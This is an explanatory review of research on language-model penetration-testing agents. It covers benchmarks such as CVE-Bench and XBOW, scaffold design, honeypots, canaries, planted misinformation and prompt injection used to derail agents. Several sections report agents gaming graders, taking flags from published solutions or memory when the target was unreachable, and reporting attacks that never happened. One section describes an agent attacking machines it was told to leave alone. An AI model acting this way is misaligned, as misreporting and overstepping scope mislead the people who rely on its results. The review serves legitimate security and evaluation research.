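# Language-model penetration-testing agents: how well they work and how deception derails them

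## What penetration-testing agents and deceptive environments are

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Until recently, skilled people did nearly all of this work by hand, with some help from software. Since 2023, researchers have given more and more of it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A penetration-testing agent, or pentesting agent, is a language model that runs a penetration test through software tools and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Criminals can run the same kind of agent without permission, so defenders have begun to ask whether the tricks they have long used on human intruders, such as fake servers and fake passwords, also work on models.

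### The stages of a penetration test

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a penetration test to a visit to the doctor, because it is better to learn about high blood pressure while it can still be treated. The tester uses the tools and techniques that a real adversary might use. In most tests, according to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, testers look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would.

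*Penetration Testing*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divide the work into stages in much the same order. The tester first finds out which machines exist and what software they run, then looks for weaknesses, such as an out-of-date program or an unchanged factory password. The tester uses one of these to get a foothold, often an ordinary user's account on one machine. That account may not give much access, so the tester tries to raise privileges (turn ordinary access into an administrator's) and move laterally (from one compromised machine or account to another) until something valuable is within reach. Finally, the tester writes a report that the client can act on, with the findings, the evidence for them and advice on repairs.

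*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) distinguishes external tests, which begin outside the client's systems, from internal ones, in which the client gives the tester some access at the start and the tester tries to gain more. Many experiments with agents follow the internal pattern. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a study by Tracebit, which sells deception products, each agent began with a low-privilege account in a cloud environment. A good score in that study doesn't show whether the agent could have broken in from outside. Before a test, the client and tester also agree on rules of engagement, which set what the tester may do and how.

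### One turn of an agent's loop

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns text. It becomes an agent when it works in a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, which may repeat many times before any final answer, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026).

An agent testing a company's internal network might scan it and receive a text list of addresses and the services running at each. The model reads the list along with its task and its notes from earlier turns. One machine looks like a file server, so the model writes a request to list the folders that guests may open. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the scaffold, the ordinary software around it, runs the right tool and returns the output. The output shows a folder named after the accounts department. The agent notes that the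 folder is open but not yet read, and the model reads that note on the next turn.

The model supplies knowledge of how systems fail and decides what to try. The tools determine what it can do, and they sometimes fail. He et al. cite one system in which about a fifth of failures came from faulty tool calls rather than bad reasoning. The scaffold connects the model to the tools and may also split the work among several copies of the model, with a planner that keeps track of the overall picture and workers that each handle one job.

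Memory is hard to manage because a long test produces far more tool output than a model can take in at once. Scaffolds therefore compress the output. Some summarise each result before adding it to the notes. In one system that He and colleagues describe, each worker sees only the five most recent messages. Compression keeps the model focused on the current task but can drop details that matter later.

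Penetration-testing agents also work within a budget. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker as a planner, a memory, a set of tools and a stopping rule, with a limited number of tool calls. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model 25 web requests, 30 turns, 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and three minutes. In a run with no decoys, the model found the key it needed, then tried it at the wrong addresses until time ran out. It might have succeeded with another ten minutes. So when an agent fails in an environment with decoys, the decoys may not be the cause.

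Zhang, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, analysed 28 systems and ran five of them. They found that some failures came from missing tools and poor prompts, which engineers can readily fix. Other failures persisted whatever the tooling. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to the agents' lack of a running estimate of task difficulty, which they found largely regardless of the underlying model. If they are right, an agent in a deceptive environment has no good way to decide when to abandon a fake target, because it cannot tell a hard path from a hopeless one.

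### Early history

The first well-known system, *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), relied on a human expert to carry out each step the model proposed and type the result back in, so it was not an agent in today's sense. The expert was told to add no ideas, even on seeing an obvious mistake. Before building the system, Deng, Liu and colleagues tested existing models on 13 practice targets, and the best, GPT-4, completed five. The most common cause of failure was lost context: the models forgot earlier findings and focused too heavily on their most recent task. PentestGPT addressed this with a written task tree that recorded what the tester had done and what remained. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, had software run the model's commands automatically on a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine. Later work, which He and colleagues trace through 81 papers, moved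 to single agents with direct access to tools, then to teams of agents, and from 2025 to models that developers train by rewarding outcomes a program can check, such as gaining administrator rights.

### Honeypots, canaries, decoys and planted misinformation

A decoy is any fake asset that a defender places for an attacker to find, such as a printer that appears in the company's network directory but does not exist. The more specific terms overlap in the literature, so it helps to define each one.

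A honeypot is a fake or isolated system with no ordinary use, such as a payroll server that handles no real payments, which defenders set up to attract and record attackers. In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) date the tactic to at least the 1980s and give it two purposes: to keep attackers busy, and to learn about them sooner, either by studying their methods or by noticing a breach early. Honeypots range from simple simulations, which are cheap and safe but not very convincing, to real machines, which are more convincing but riskier for their owner. Much of defenders' recent interest in language models comes from the hope of getting the realism without the risk.

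A canary, also called a honeytoken, is a fake credential, file or resource that raises an alert when somebody touches it. For example, a login left in a forgotten spreadsheet might open nothing but notify the security team when someone uses it. Staff have no reason to use a fake login, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Ghifiardi found an exception in one trial, where an agent doing legitimate work used the planted key instead of the correct one in its instructions and lost its access.

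Planted misinformation is false text left where an attacker will read it and may believe it. A maintenance note might claim that the company retired a server last year, when staff still use it daily. Tracebit planted a fake report of an earlier penetration test that described real targets as canaries, which made them look like traps. A honeypot does the opposite by making something worthless look real.

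Any of these can be static, meaning they are in place before the attack begins, or adaptive, meaning the defender's software creates or changes them in response to what the attacker does. AgentSnare, Wang and colleagues' system, is adaptive. When an agent looks into a part of the fake environment that does not exist yet, a small language model generates it, and a separate program keeps the new details consistent with everything the agent has already seen.

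### False information and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model should only be reading, and written so that the model will obey it as an instruction. In a harmless example from The Record, a security news site, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. Developers try to train models to favour their real instructions, or to mark which text is data. The attack can still work because, as NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns, these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

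False information can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. The maintenance note about the retired server contains no command, and an agent that skips the server after reading it has reasoned sensibly from a false premise, as a human tester might. Even a model that perfectly ignored stray instructions would remain open to false information, because penetration testing requires it to treat what it finds on a network as evidence.

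Defenders use both false information and injected instructions, sometimes together. Ghifiardi describes an earlier system, Mantis, that puts prompt injections inside decoy services. Ghifiardi used ordinary fake assets instead, so that the defence would not depend on the quirks of a particular model. Some traps fit neither category neatly. Tracebit's earliest traps were short strings meant to trigger an attacking model's safety training. A fake report that warns readers away from certain machines combines a false claim with advice. The distinction still matters when interpreting experiments, because an experiment with injected instructions does not show that the same model would believe a false document.

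### Why the loop gives deception a hold

Wang and colleagues write the growth of the history inside their decoy environment as

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \parallel (a_t, o_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that comes back, and the bars mean "with this added at the end". An agent's own memory grows in much the same way, apart from whatever its scaffold trims. The next action depends on that memory. A defender who controls even one observation therefore has some influence over every later decision that draws on it, and the agent's own follow-up can bring more false observations in. A fake login leads to a fake database, the fake database mentions a fake backup server, and each discovery seems to confirm the one before.

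There are two reasons not to overstate this. First, an observation has no effect on an agent that never makes it. In Ghifiardi's first trials, the model found a real leaked key at once and had no need to look at the nearby decoys. Second, later evidence can undo the effect of earlier evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that decoys should adapt because capable agents notice when a fixed decoy does not fit its surroundings and go back to the real target. How long a false belief survives therefore depends on the model, the memory its scaffold keeps and what else the model can check.

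Agents can also mislead themselves. He and colleagues report a failure in which a model makes up the results of a tool it never ran, then treats them as real. The agent's notes then contain a false observation that nobody planted. Deng and colleagues' practice machines had a human-made equivalent, which testers call rabbit holes. These are services that look vulnerable but lead nowhere.

### What counts as effective, and what counts as derailed

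In most published scores, an agent counts as effective if it reaches a goal, such as opening a protected file or retrieving a "flag", a secret string that the test's designers hid on the target. This measure is easy to check but rather coarse. An agent that completes every step except submitting the flag gets the same zero as one that never made a serious attempt, as He and colleagues point out.

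A client who pays for a report cares more about whether its findings are true than whether the agent reached its goal. An agent could reach the goal on one machine and report ten flaws that don't exist on others. Deng and colleagues left harmless targets out of their benchmark, so it could not measure how often a model raises a false alarm. *The state of AI for security*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that a fast tool with too many false alarms saves no time, because engineers investigate the false alarms and stop trusting the findings that matter. Nie and colleagues add that success on a task does not show whether the agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its authorised scope.

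Running these agents also takes time, human attention and money for model fees. PentestGPT solved four of ten live practice challenges for $131.50 in fees, or about $33 per solved challenge, counting the fees for failed attempts.

Derailment is a measurable loss of progress, accuracy or efficiency caused by deception. In its simplest form, the agent wastes calls and time on things that are not real. It may still reach its goal. With one of Tracebit's traps in place, a model reached an objective in every run but took much longer, and that delay may be enough for a defender who needs time to respond.

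An agent can also produce false findings. It may report that it has broken into a system when it has broken into a copy, or conclude that a vulnerable machine is a trap and leave it alone. Either mistake may take little time, and an agent that stops early because of a false belief can cost little to run.

Using a canary alerts the defender, who may then revoke the agent's access, even if the agent was making excellent progress and its notes were accurate. Detection can end a criminal's operation, but its effect on an authorised test depends on the test's terms. Radack describes overt tests, which the client's technical staff know about, and covert ones, which only senior management has approved. In an overt test, a canary alert may only add a line to the report, while in a covert test the client also wants to learn how staff react to it.

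## Benchmark tests on single machines and web applications

Models are much better at answering questions about security than at doing security work. In CAIBench, a collection of security benchmarks, models that scored about 70% on knowledge tests fell to roughly 20% to 40% in multi-step attack and defence, according to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). Researchers therefore mostly test agents by having them try to break into systems. The simplest tests use a single machine or web application, which makes them fairly easy to repeat and mark.

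### Puzzles, real flaws and whole machines

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions for human hackers. The designers build a small vulnerable program or website and hide a string, called a flag, in it. The agent gets an address or some files and a short statement of the task. It succeeds if it submits the right string, which a program checks automatically against the flag. Several research groups use XBOW, a set of 104 web puzzles of this kind across 26 categories of weakness. In DeepRed, a benchmark by Plotnikov, van Deursen and colleagues (2026), the agent works from an attack machine with a terminal and, if the experimenters allow it, web search.

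Other benchmarks use real software flaws listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The designers install a version of the software that still has the flaw. Depending on the experiment, the agent gets a description of the flaw or only the software's address. It succeeds if it does something harmful, such as reading a protected file, and a program on the target checks whether this happened.

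In tests on whole machines, the agent gets little more than a network address and has to find out what the machine runs, work out which service is weak and take control. Some of these machines come from websites where human testers practise. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five existing systems and their own, PentestGPT v2, on 13 such machines. They counted a machine as solved when the agent gained full administrator control. The existing systems solved between four and eight machines, depending on the model, and PentestGPT v2 solved 12. Practice sites seldom have a built-in way for software to confirm a break-in, so some researchers build their own machines.

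### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, including WordPress plugins, online shops and AI tools. All 40 appeared in the US government's vulnerability database between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and all are rated "critical", meaning they score at least 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. To make sure every task had a solution, the team reproduced a working exploit for each flaw, which took 5 to 24 hours of human work per flaw.

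Each application runs in its own isolated set of containers, which are lightweight virtual machines. The agent gets the application's address, a list of goals and a list of forbidden actions, such as attacking the grading software or guessing passwords by brute force. It succeeds if it achieves any one of eight effects:

- making the website stop responding
- reading files on the server
- creating a file where users should have no access
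- changing the database
- reading a secret table in the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary account's privileges
- making the server send a request to a forbidden address

Only 24 of the applications have both a login page and a separate database, so some goals do not apply to every application. A grading program runs in the same container as the application and checks for the effects. For example, to prove that it has read a file, the agent must send the contents to a set address, where the grader checks them. To detect a change to the database, the grader checks whether a table's fingerprint is different.

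Zhu and colleagues ran every task in two settings. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent must find the flaw unaided, as if nobody had reported it, and in the "one-day" setting it also gets the short public description of the flaw. The first scores were low. With GPT-4o and five attempts at each task, the best result was 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting.

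Because the grader checks only the effects of an attack, an agent can pass by a route that nobody planned. In one run, the agent had a description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. Finding the login flaw would be useful to a client, but it is wrong to count the run as a successful exploit of the flaw described.

Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen a great deal. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on version 1.0 of the benchmark. Auditors had found grading problems in that version. Version 2.0 fixed some of them, and version 2.1.0 replaced one success criterion with a stricter one, the ability to run code on the server. The rise from 2025 is so large that most of it is probably real, but the 90% may include some passes that the current grader would reject.

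### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. The number of attempts matters because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same unchanging target, which consisted of a deliberately insecure web shop and two other weak services. The most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fully exploited the target in 85 runs, while the least successful, the small open model qwen2.5-coder:14b, did so in 25.

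If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For the small model in Erdem's experiment, $p$ is about 0.25. Its chance of success is therefore 25% with one attempt, 58% with three and 76% with five. Counting the best of five attempts instead of a single attempt could triple the reported score for the same agent.

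Over a whole benchmark, extra attempts usually help less than this formula suggests, because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are beyond it. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5 as the model, twice over the 104 XBOW puzzles. Codex solved 70 puzzles each time, a pass@1 of 67.3%. It solved 59 in both runs, so it solved 70 + 70 − 59 = 81 at least once, a pass@2 of 77.9%. If Codex had had the same 67.3% chance of solving every puzzle, the formula would have predicted about 89%.

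The relevant figure depends on who is using the agent. Pass@k matters to a criminal who can easily retry and does not mind being noticed. A client who pays for one test cares about pass@1, and perhaps even more about the 59 puzzles that the agent solved both times.

### Nineteen models against 300 servers

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test on whole machines. They thought earlier benchmarks gave agents too much information and too little to search through. They chose 30 known flaws that let an attacker run code on the machine, and built ten servers with each one. Half of the servers (Tier 1) had one up-to-date service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other half (Tier 2) had three.

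The agent got its own address, the target's address, a statement that the test was authorised and an instruction to gain remote control of the server. Its tools were a network scanner, a program that identifies website software and Metasploit, a public library of ready-made exploits. The simple scaffold kept the last three turns in full, summarised everything earlier and gave no advice on how to attack. A run ended when the agent succeeded, or after about 40 steps or 40 minutes. The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent had a live session through which it could give the server commands.

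Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, taking control of 69.3% of the Tier 1 servers and 68.7% of those in Tier 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind, with 68.0% and 66.0%. The weakest of the 19 models, Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, took control of 12.0% and 10.7%.

These are pass@3 scores, because Luo and colleagues counted a server as taken over if any of three trials succeeded. The headline figure of 69.3% is the best model's score on the easier tier with three tries. Each flaw appears on ten of the 300 servers, so an agent that can exploit one flaw may collect up to ten successes for it.

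The extra services made surprisingly little difference. Success rates were on average about 7% higher, in relative terms, in Tier 1 than in Tier 2. This is relevant to deception because a working but useless service is a mild distraction. But these services were ordinary software, not designed to attract attackers, so the result is weak evidence about decoys.

Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of failures to tools that could not do the job and 42% to the model's misuse of capable tools. In some cases, the exploit library had nothing for the flaw in question. TermiAgent, a system in He and colleagues' survey, addresses this shortage with containers for 1,378 known vulnerabilities. In other cases, the library had the right exploit, but the model missed it because its search phrase was too specific. Some agents kept working on a secure service until they ran out of steps. When they did give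 up, they sometimes moved to another secure service.

In one successful attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw that became public in April 2025, although the model's training data ended in January and it had no web access. It identified the program on the server, searched the exploit library for the program's name and found a suitable entry. It did not need to know about the flaw or discover it, because somebody else had already packaged the exploit. The test's scores are therefore better evidence of how well agents attack unpatched servers than of how well they find new flaws.

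Among the models with a score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, those with higher scores tended to break in more often, with correlations of 0.89 in Tier 1 and 0.83 in Tier 2. All 19 models date from December 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably break in more often on the same servers.

### How much the scaffold adds

Papers on new penetration-testing agents often introduce an elaborate scaffold and a newer model at the same time. If the score goes up, readers cannot tell which one caused the improvement. Dhakal and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by running general-purpose coding agents, which have no special security features, on XBOW.

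They began with GPT-5 and compared three such agents. Codex solved 70 puzzles on its first pass, against 57 for OpenCode and 58 for Pi, so even general scaffolds differ a good deal with the same model. The two weaker agents were cheaper, partly because they gave up sooner on puzzles they were failing. Codex may have had an advantage because it and all the models came from OpenAI. The researchers then tested two versions of Codex's prompt with added security instructions. With either version, Codex solved fewer puzzles and cost more.

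Dhakal and colleagues also compared Codex with published results for two specialised systems. MAPTA, which splits the work among several roles, solved 76.9% of the puzzles with GPT-5, while plain Codex averaged 67.3%. MAPTA also cost less, at about 21 cents per puzzle against 27. PentestGPT v2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, against 79.8% for Codex. Specialised scaffolds thus seem to add five to ten percentage points. However, Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either system, and they had to repair about 40 of the puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the set-up.

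Newer models added more:

| Model in plain Codex | Average pass@1 | Pass@2 | Cost of one pass over 104 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | $69.53 |

The researchers let GPT-5.5 spend up to $5 per puzzle, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5. The bigger budget explains only part of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 puzzles for $0.75 or less each. With GPT-5.5, the plain coding agent also beat the best score Deng and colleagues (2026) reported for PentestGPT v2, which was 91% with Claude Opus 4.5.

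Deng and colleagues' (2026) own experiments support the same conclusion. The five existing systems they tested solved between 27% and 39% of the XBOW puzzles with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. All five improved, and the relative gap between best and worst roughly halved. Their explanation is that much of the older scaffolding made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as a short context window. All five did worse with GPT-5 than plain Codex did with the same model, although differences in budget and repairs make the two studies hard to compare directly.

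### Planning, memory and recurring failures

A better scaffold can make an agent more consistent even when it does not extend what the agent can do. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three scaffolds of increasing complexity and ran each three times on 30 XBOW puzzles with GPT-5. In the first, a single agent did everything. The second added an evaluator, another copy of the model that could reject a proposed action before it ran. The third also added a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan for the others to follow.

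All three designs solved 19 of the 30 puzzles in at least one of three runs, so reporting only pass@3 would have hidden the differences between them. The single agent solved 12 puzzles in all three runs, the design with an evaluator solved 14, and the design with a planner solved 16. Planning also cut the average number of steps from about 32 to 24 and the cost per puzzle from $0.90 to $0.59, but it lengthened the average run from less than six minutes to more than 15.

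The single agent tended to get sidetracked. In one run, it confirmed a usable weakness, then spent six steps on unrelated guesses before coming back to exploit it. In another, it found a way past the site's defences with about 20 steps left, then searched the site's image files for the flag until it ran out of steps. Agents with a plan to follow got sidetracked less and gave up earlier on puzzles they could not solve.

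Bouchari and colleagues attributed the ceiling of 19 to "fundamental limitations" in how language models reason about security, but their own findings and later results make that look unlikely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also solved 19 and failed on the same kinds of puzzle, including business logic flaws, where the attacker abuses a site's intended workflow, and cross-site scripting, where a malicious script runs in a visitor's browser. Bouchari and colleagues traced the scripting failures to the lack of a browser. In Dhakal and colleagues' later experiment, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 96% of its attempts at scripting puzzles and 86% of those at business logic puzzles.

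Memory problems have been harder to remove. Deng and colleagues (2026) read 200 records of failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning and memory. In the larger group, agents most often failed because they forgot information, such as a password found early on and needed later. Others settled on one line of attack too soon, or kept gathering information and never used it. Giving one system the missing tool documentation raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38% but did not reduce the planning failures. Those fell from 58% to 27% only when the researchers had the agents estimate how hard each path was.

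Erdem's 400 runs also suggest that memory affects whether agents reuse login details. Only agents in the set-ups that kept the most conversation history tried details found on one service on another. They did so in 57% of runs with one model and 49% with another. Agents that could see only the last five exchanges never did. The models also differed between set-ups, so memory may not explain the difference.

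Short puzzles probably hide much of this weakness. Most XBOW tasks take one to three steps, and Deng and colleagues (2026) found that better tools would resolve about two-thirds of the failures on them. On a simulated company network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of failures remained regardless of the tools. An agent that scores above 90% on XBOW may therefore still lose track of its attack in a longer test.

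### Hints and memorised solutions

Small differences in what the agent is told can change its score a lot. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) tested whether models could turn ordinary accounts on Linux machines into administrator accounts. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in up to 66% of the test cases without hints and 83% with a high-level hint. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, hints raised the rate from 16% to 50%. Luo and colleagues criticize some benchmarks for giving away service versions, points of entry or even parts of the attack. Hints can be realistic, since real attackers also read public descriptions of flaws, but scores with and without hints measure different things.

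Another problem with public benchmarks is that a model's training data may include the answers, because competitors often publish their solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles. Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag in each puzzle so that a model could not repeat an old one, but the model could still have learned how the puzzle worked from a published solution.

Tests on new puzzles give some idea of how much this matters. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites CTFusion, a benchmark whose developers tested agents on both reused puzzles and puzzles from live competitions. The agents solved 14.4% of the reused puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones, though some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty. Web access raised one agent's score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags came straight from published solutions. According to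 He and colleagues' summary of the same work, the developers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% when they removed those cases.

### Flags that agents did not earn

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched its records for this kind of cheating in late 2025. Its staff used a language model to flag suspicious runs and then checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, they found that GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online in three runs, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. Every model they examined had also tried to guess a flag at least once, but none guessed correctly. In another case, a task's configuration file accidentally contained the solution, and agents found it.

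CAISI also runs a private version of CVE-Bench, on which several models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. One task required the agent to crash a server by exploiting a specific bug. GPT-4o instead sent the server so much random data that it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. Some tasks had loopholes that several models found. CVE-Bench's developers have since released an update that closes some of them.

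"Cheating" may be a misleading word for some of this. If an agent is told to make a website stop responding and does so by flooding it with traffic, it has done what it was told. The result doesn't show whether the agent understood that the designers wanted something else, but the score is wrong in either case.

Milner and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale by running six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four well-known benchmarks. For each run, they determined when the agent first carried out a real attack, when the flag first appeared, and where it came from. They counted a flag as earned if it came from the target after a real attack. Two language models from different companies judged each run. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the "earned" labels and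 86.7% of the labels for flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Executed attacks supported 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the answer by reasoning, which a human checked, but ran nothing that demonstrated it. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. This standard is strict, because an agent that correctly works out a cipher by reasoning has still solved the puzzle. If such cases count, the agents earned about 84% of the flags.

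Agents rarely looked up or remembered answers, which fits what CAISI found. This accounted for 17 of the unsupported flags, while 151 came from puzzles that exposed the flag, so the agent could read it without an attack. The main fault was therefore in the puzzles. The share of unsupported flags was highest on Cybench, at 31% of recovered flags, even though agents recovered the fewest flags on that benchmark.

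In two of the runs, the agent obtained the flag even though the test was broken. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag, apparently from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded both runs as successes, but the useful thing for the agent to report was that it could not reach the target.

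Milner and colleagues found no easy way to catch such cases. A simple search for suspicious commands matched 28% of the earned flags and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it does not separate the two. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so a person or a model has to read the whole record.

### Missing defenders

Hints, memorised answers and exposed flags mostly raise scores, and so does the absence of defenders. On the servers that Luo and colleagues built, nobody watched for intruders, blocked suspicious traffic or changed passwords during the attack. The researchers expect honeypots and active defences to affect success rates in real networks. PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark in He and colleagues' survey, includes tasks behind a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. Every agent in that test scored zero on those tasks.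 The agents ran on models from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform, but it shows how much one common defence can lower scores.

These benchmarks also always give the agent something to find. Every XBOW puzzle has a flag, and every one of the 300 servers has a flaw. A real system may have no exploitable weakness, as Deng and colleagues (2026) point out, and then a good tester has to stop and say so. An agent that has faced only solvable targets has never had to make that judgement, which it also needs when a promising target turns out to be a decoy.

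## Tests on simulated company networks

Researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines built for attack and defence exercises, to find out whether an agent can carry out a whole intrusion rather than one step of it. The first machine an attacker gets into is seldom the one they want. The customer database, for example, may sit behind two other servers and accept logins from only a few staff, so the attacker has to collect passwords and permissions on the way.

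Long attacks magnify small weaknesses. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ended the run, and failures were independent, the agent would finish only

$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Agents can usually retry a failed step or look for another route, so these figures are too pessimistic. But an agent can only recover if it notices the failure and remembers the alternatives.

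Agents already tend to forget passwords they found early in a test. On a network, they may collect many passwords, and they also have to remember which part of the network each account belongs to.

### Happe and Cito's Windows network

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested agents on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice network of five Windows servers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. It groups them into domains, each run by a server called a domain controller. Anyone who controls that server controls every account in the domain. GOAD has three domains and many deliberate weaknesses. Every few minutes, scripts imitate staff using the network, and too many wrong passwords can lock an account.

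The agent started inside the network, with full control of one Linux machine. It had the usual testing tools, a list of likely usernames and a public list of common passwords, but no working login. Testers call this setup an "assumed breach" because it doesn't test how the attacker got in.

Happe and Cito used OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, for planning and the cheaper GPT-4o for the hands-on work. The planner kept a written task tree, as PentestGPT did, and assigned one task at a time. The worker had up to ten rounds to complete the task and report back, and then the scaffold erased the worker's memory.

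An account counted as compromised only if the agent recovered its password or successfully used a stolen credential instead. Professional testers checked the logs. In six two-hour runs, the agent compromised one to three accounts per run. Counting repeats, that made 11 compromises of five different accounts. A run cost $23.16 on average. The paper gives an average cost of $17.47 per account, which is the mean of the six runs' per-account costs. Dividing the total cost by all 11 compromises gives about $12.63.

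Happe and Cito compare the agent's cost of $11.58 an hour with the $100 to $300 that testing companies charge. This comparison is limited because no human tester spent two hours on the same network, and a skilled one might have found far more.

About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. Most of these errors did little harm, because the worker read the error message and tried again. The worker had more trouble when a tool reported a badly written request as a network fault. Information also got lost between the two models. The planner would ask the worker to crack a password hash without including the hash, so the worker had to search for a copy or capture it again.

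In every run, the planner also went down at least one rabbit hole, which Happe and Cito define as assigning the same task for a long stretch, such as more than five times in a row. It left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored while it pursued these dead ends, which nobody had planted.

The agent was better than ordinary scanning software at using what it read. It opened files on shared folders, found a login in a script and recognised it as useful. It also guessed passwords that suited the network's *Game of Thrones* theme, but missed a password hint in a message between two of the characters.

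### The replication report and later models

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides the logs, prompts and instructions needed to repeat the two researchers' tests. It covers five model set-ups, each with six two-hour runs. The report makes the results easier to check, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same researchers.

The set-ups with reasoning models did best. In the journal version of the study, Happe and Cito report an average of 1.83 accounts per run for o1 with GPT-4o and 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.33 for models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was the cheapest, at $0.26 per run. The small open model Qwen3 often reported successful attacks that had not happened, and it attacked machines it had been told to leave alone.

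The testers also recorded "almost there" attacks, which failed because of a small mistake. In some cases, the agent chose a suitable attack but matched the wrong domain to the server. In others, it listed account descriptions but did not notice that they contained a password. These near misses suggested that modestly better models could succeed far more often.

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) returned to GOAD with newer models and a scaffold of only 630 lines of code. They ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five times each. Both models took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of the runs. In 2025, it was still unclear whether an agent could take over even one.

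| Model | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o (2025) | 0.9 | $11.58 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

The number of accounts exaggerates the improvement in skill. An agent that controls a domain controller can copy the credentials of everyone in the domain, so one success may add many accounts at once. Newer models may also have learned about GOAD from public walkthroughs. Happe and Cito checked the original logs for signs of this, such as an agent using a GOAD password before finding it, and saw none, but that check did not cover the 2026 models. They now consider GOAD too easy to measure much further progress.

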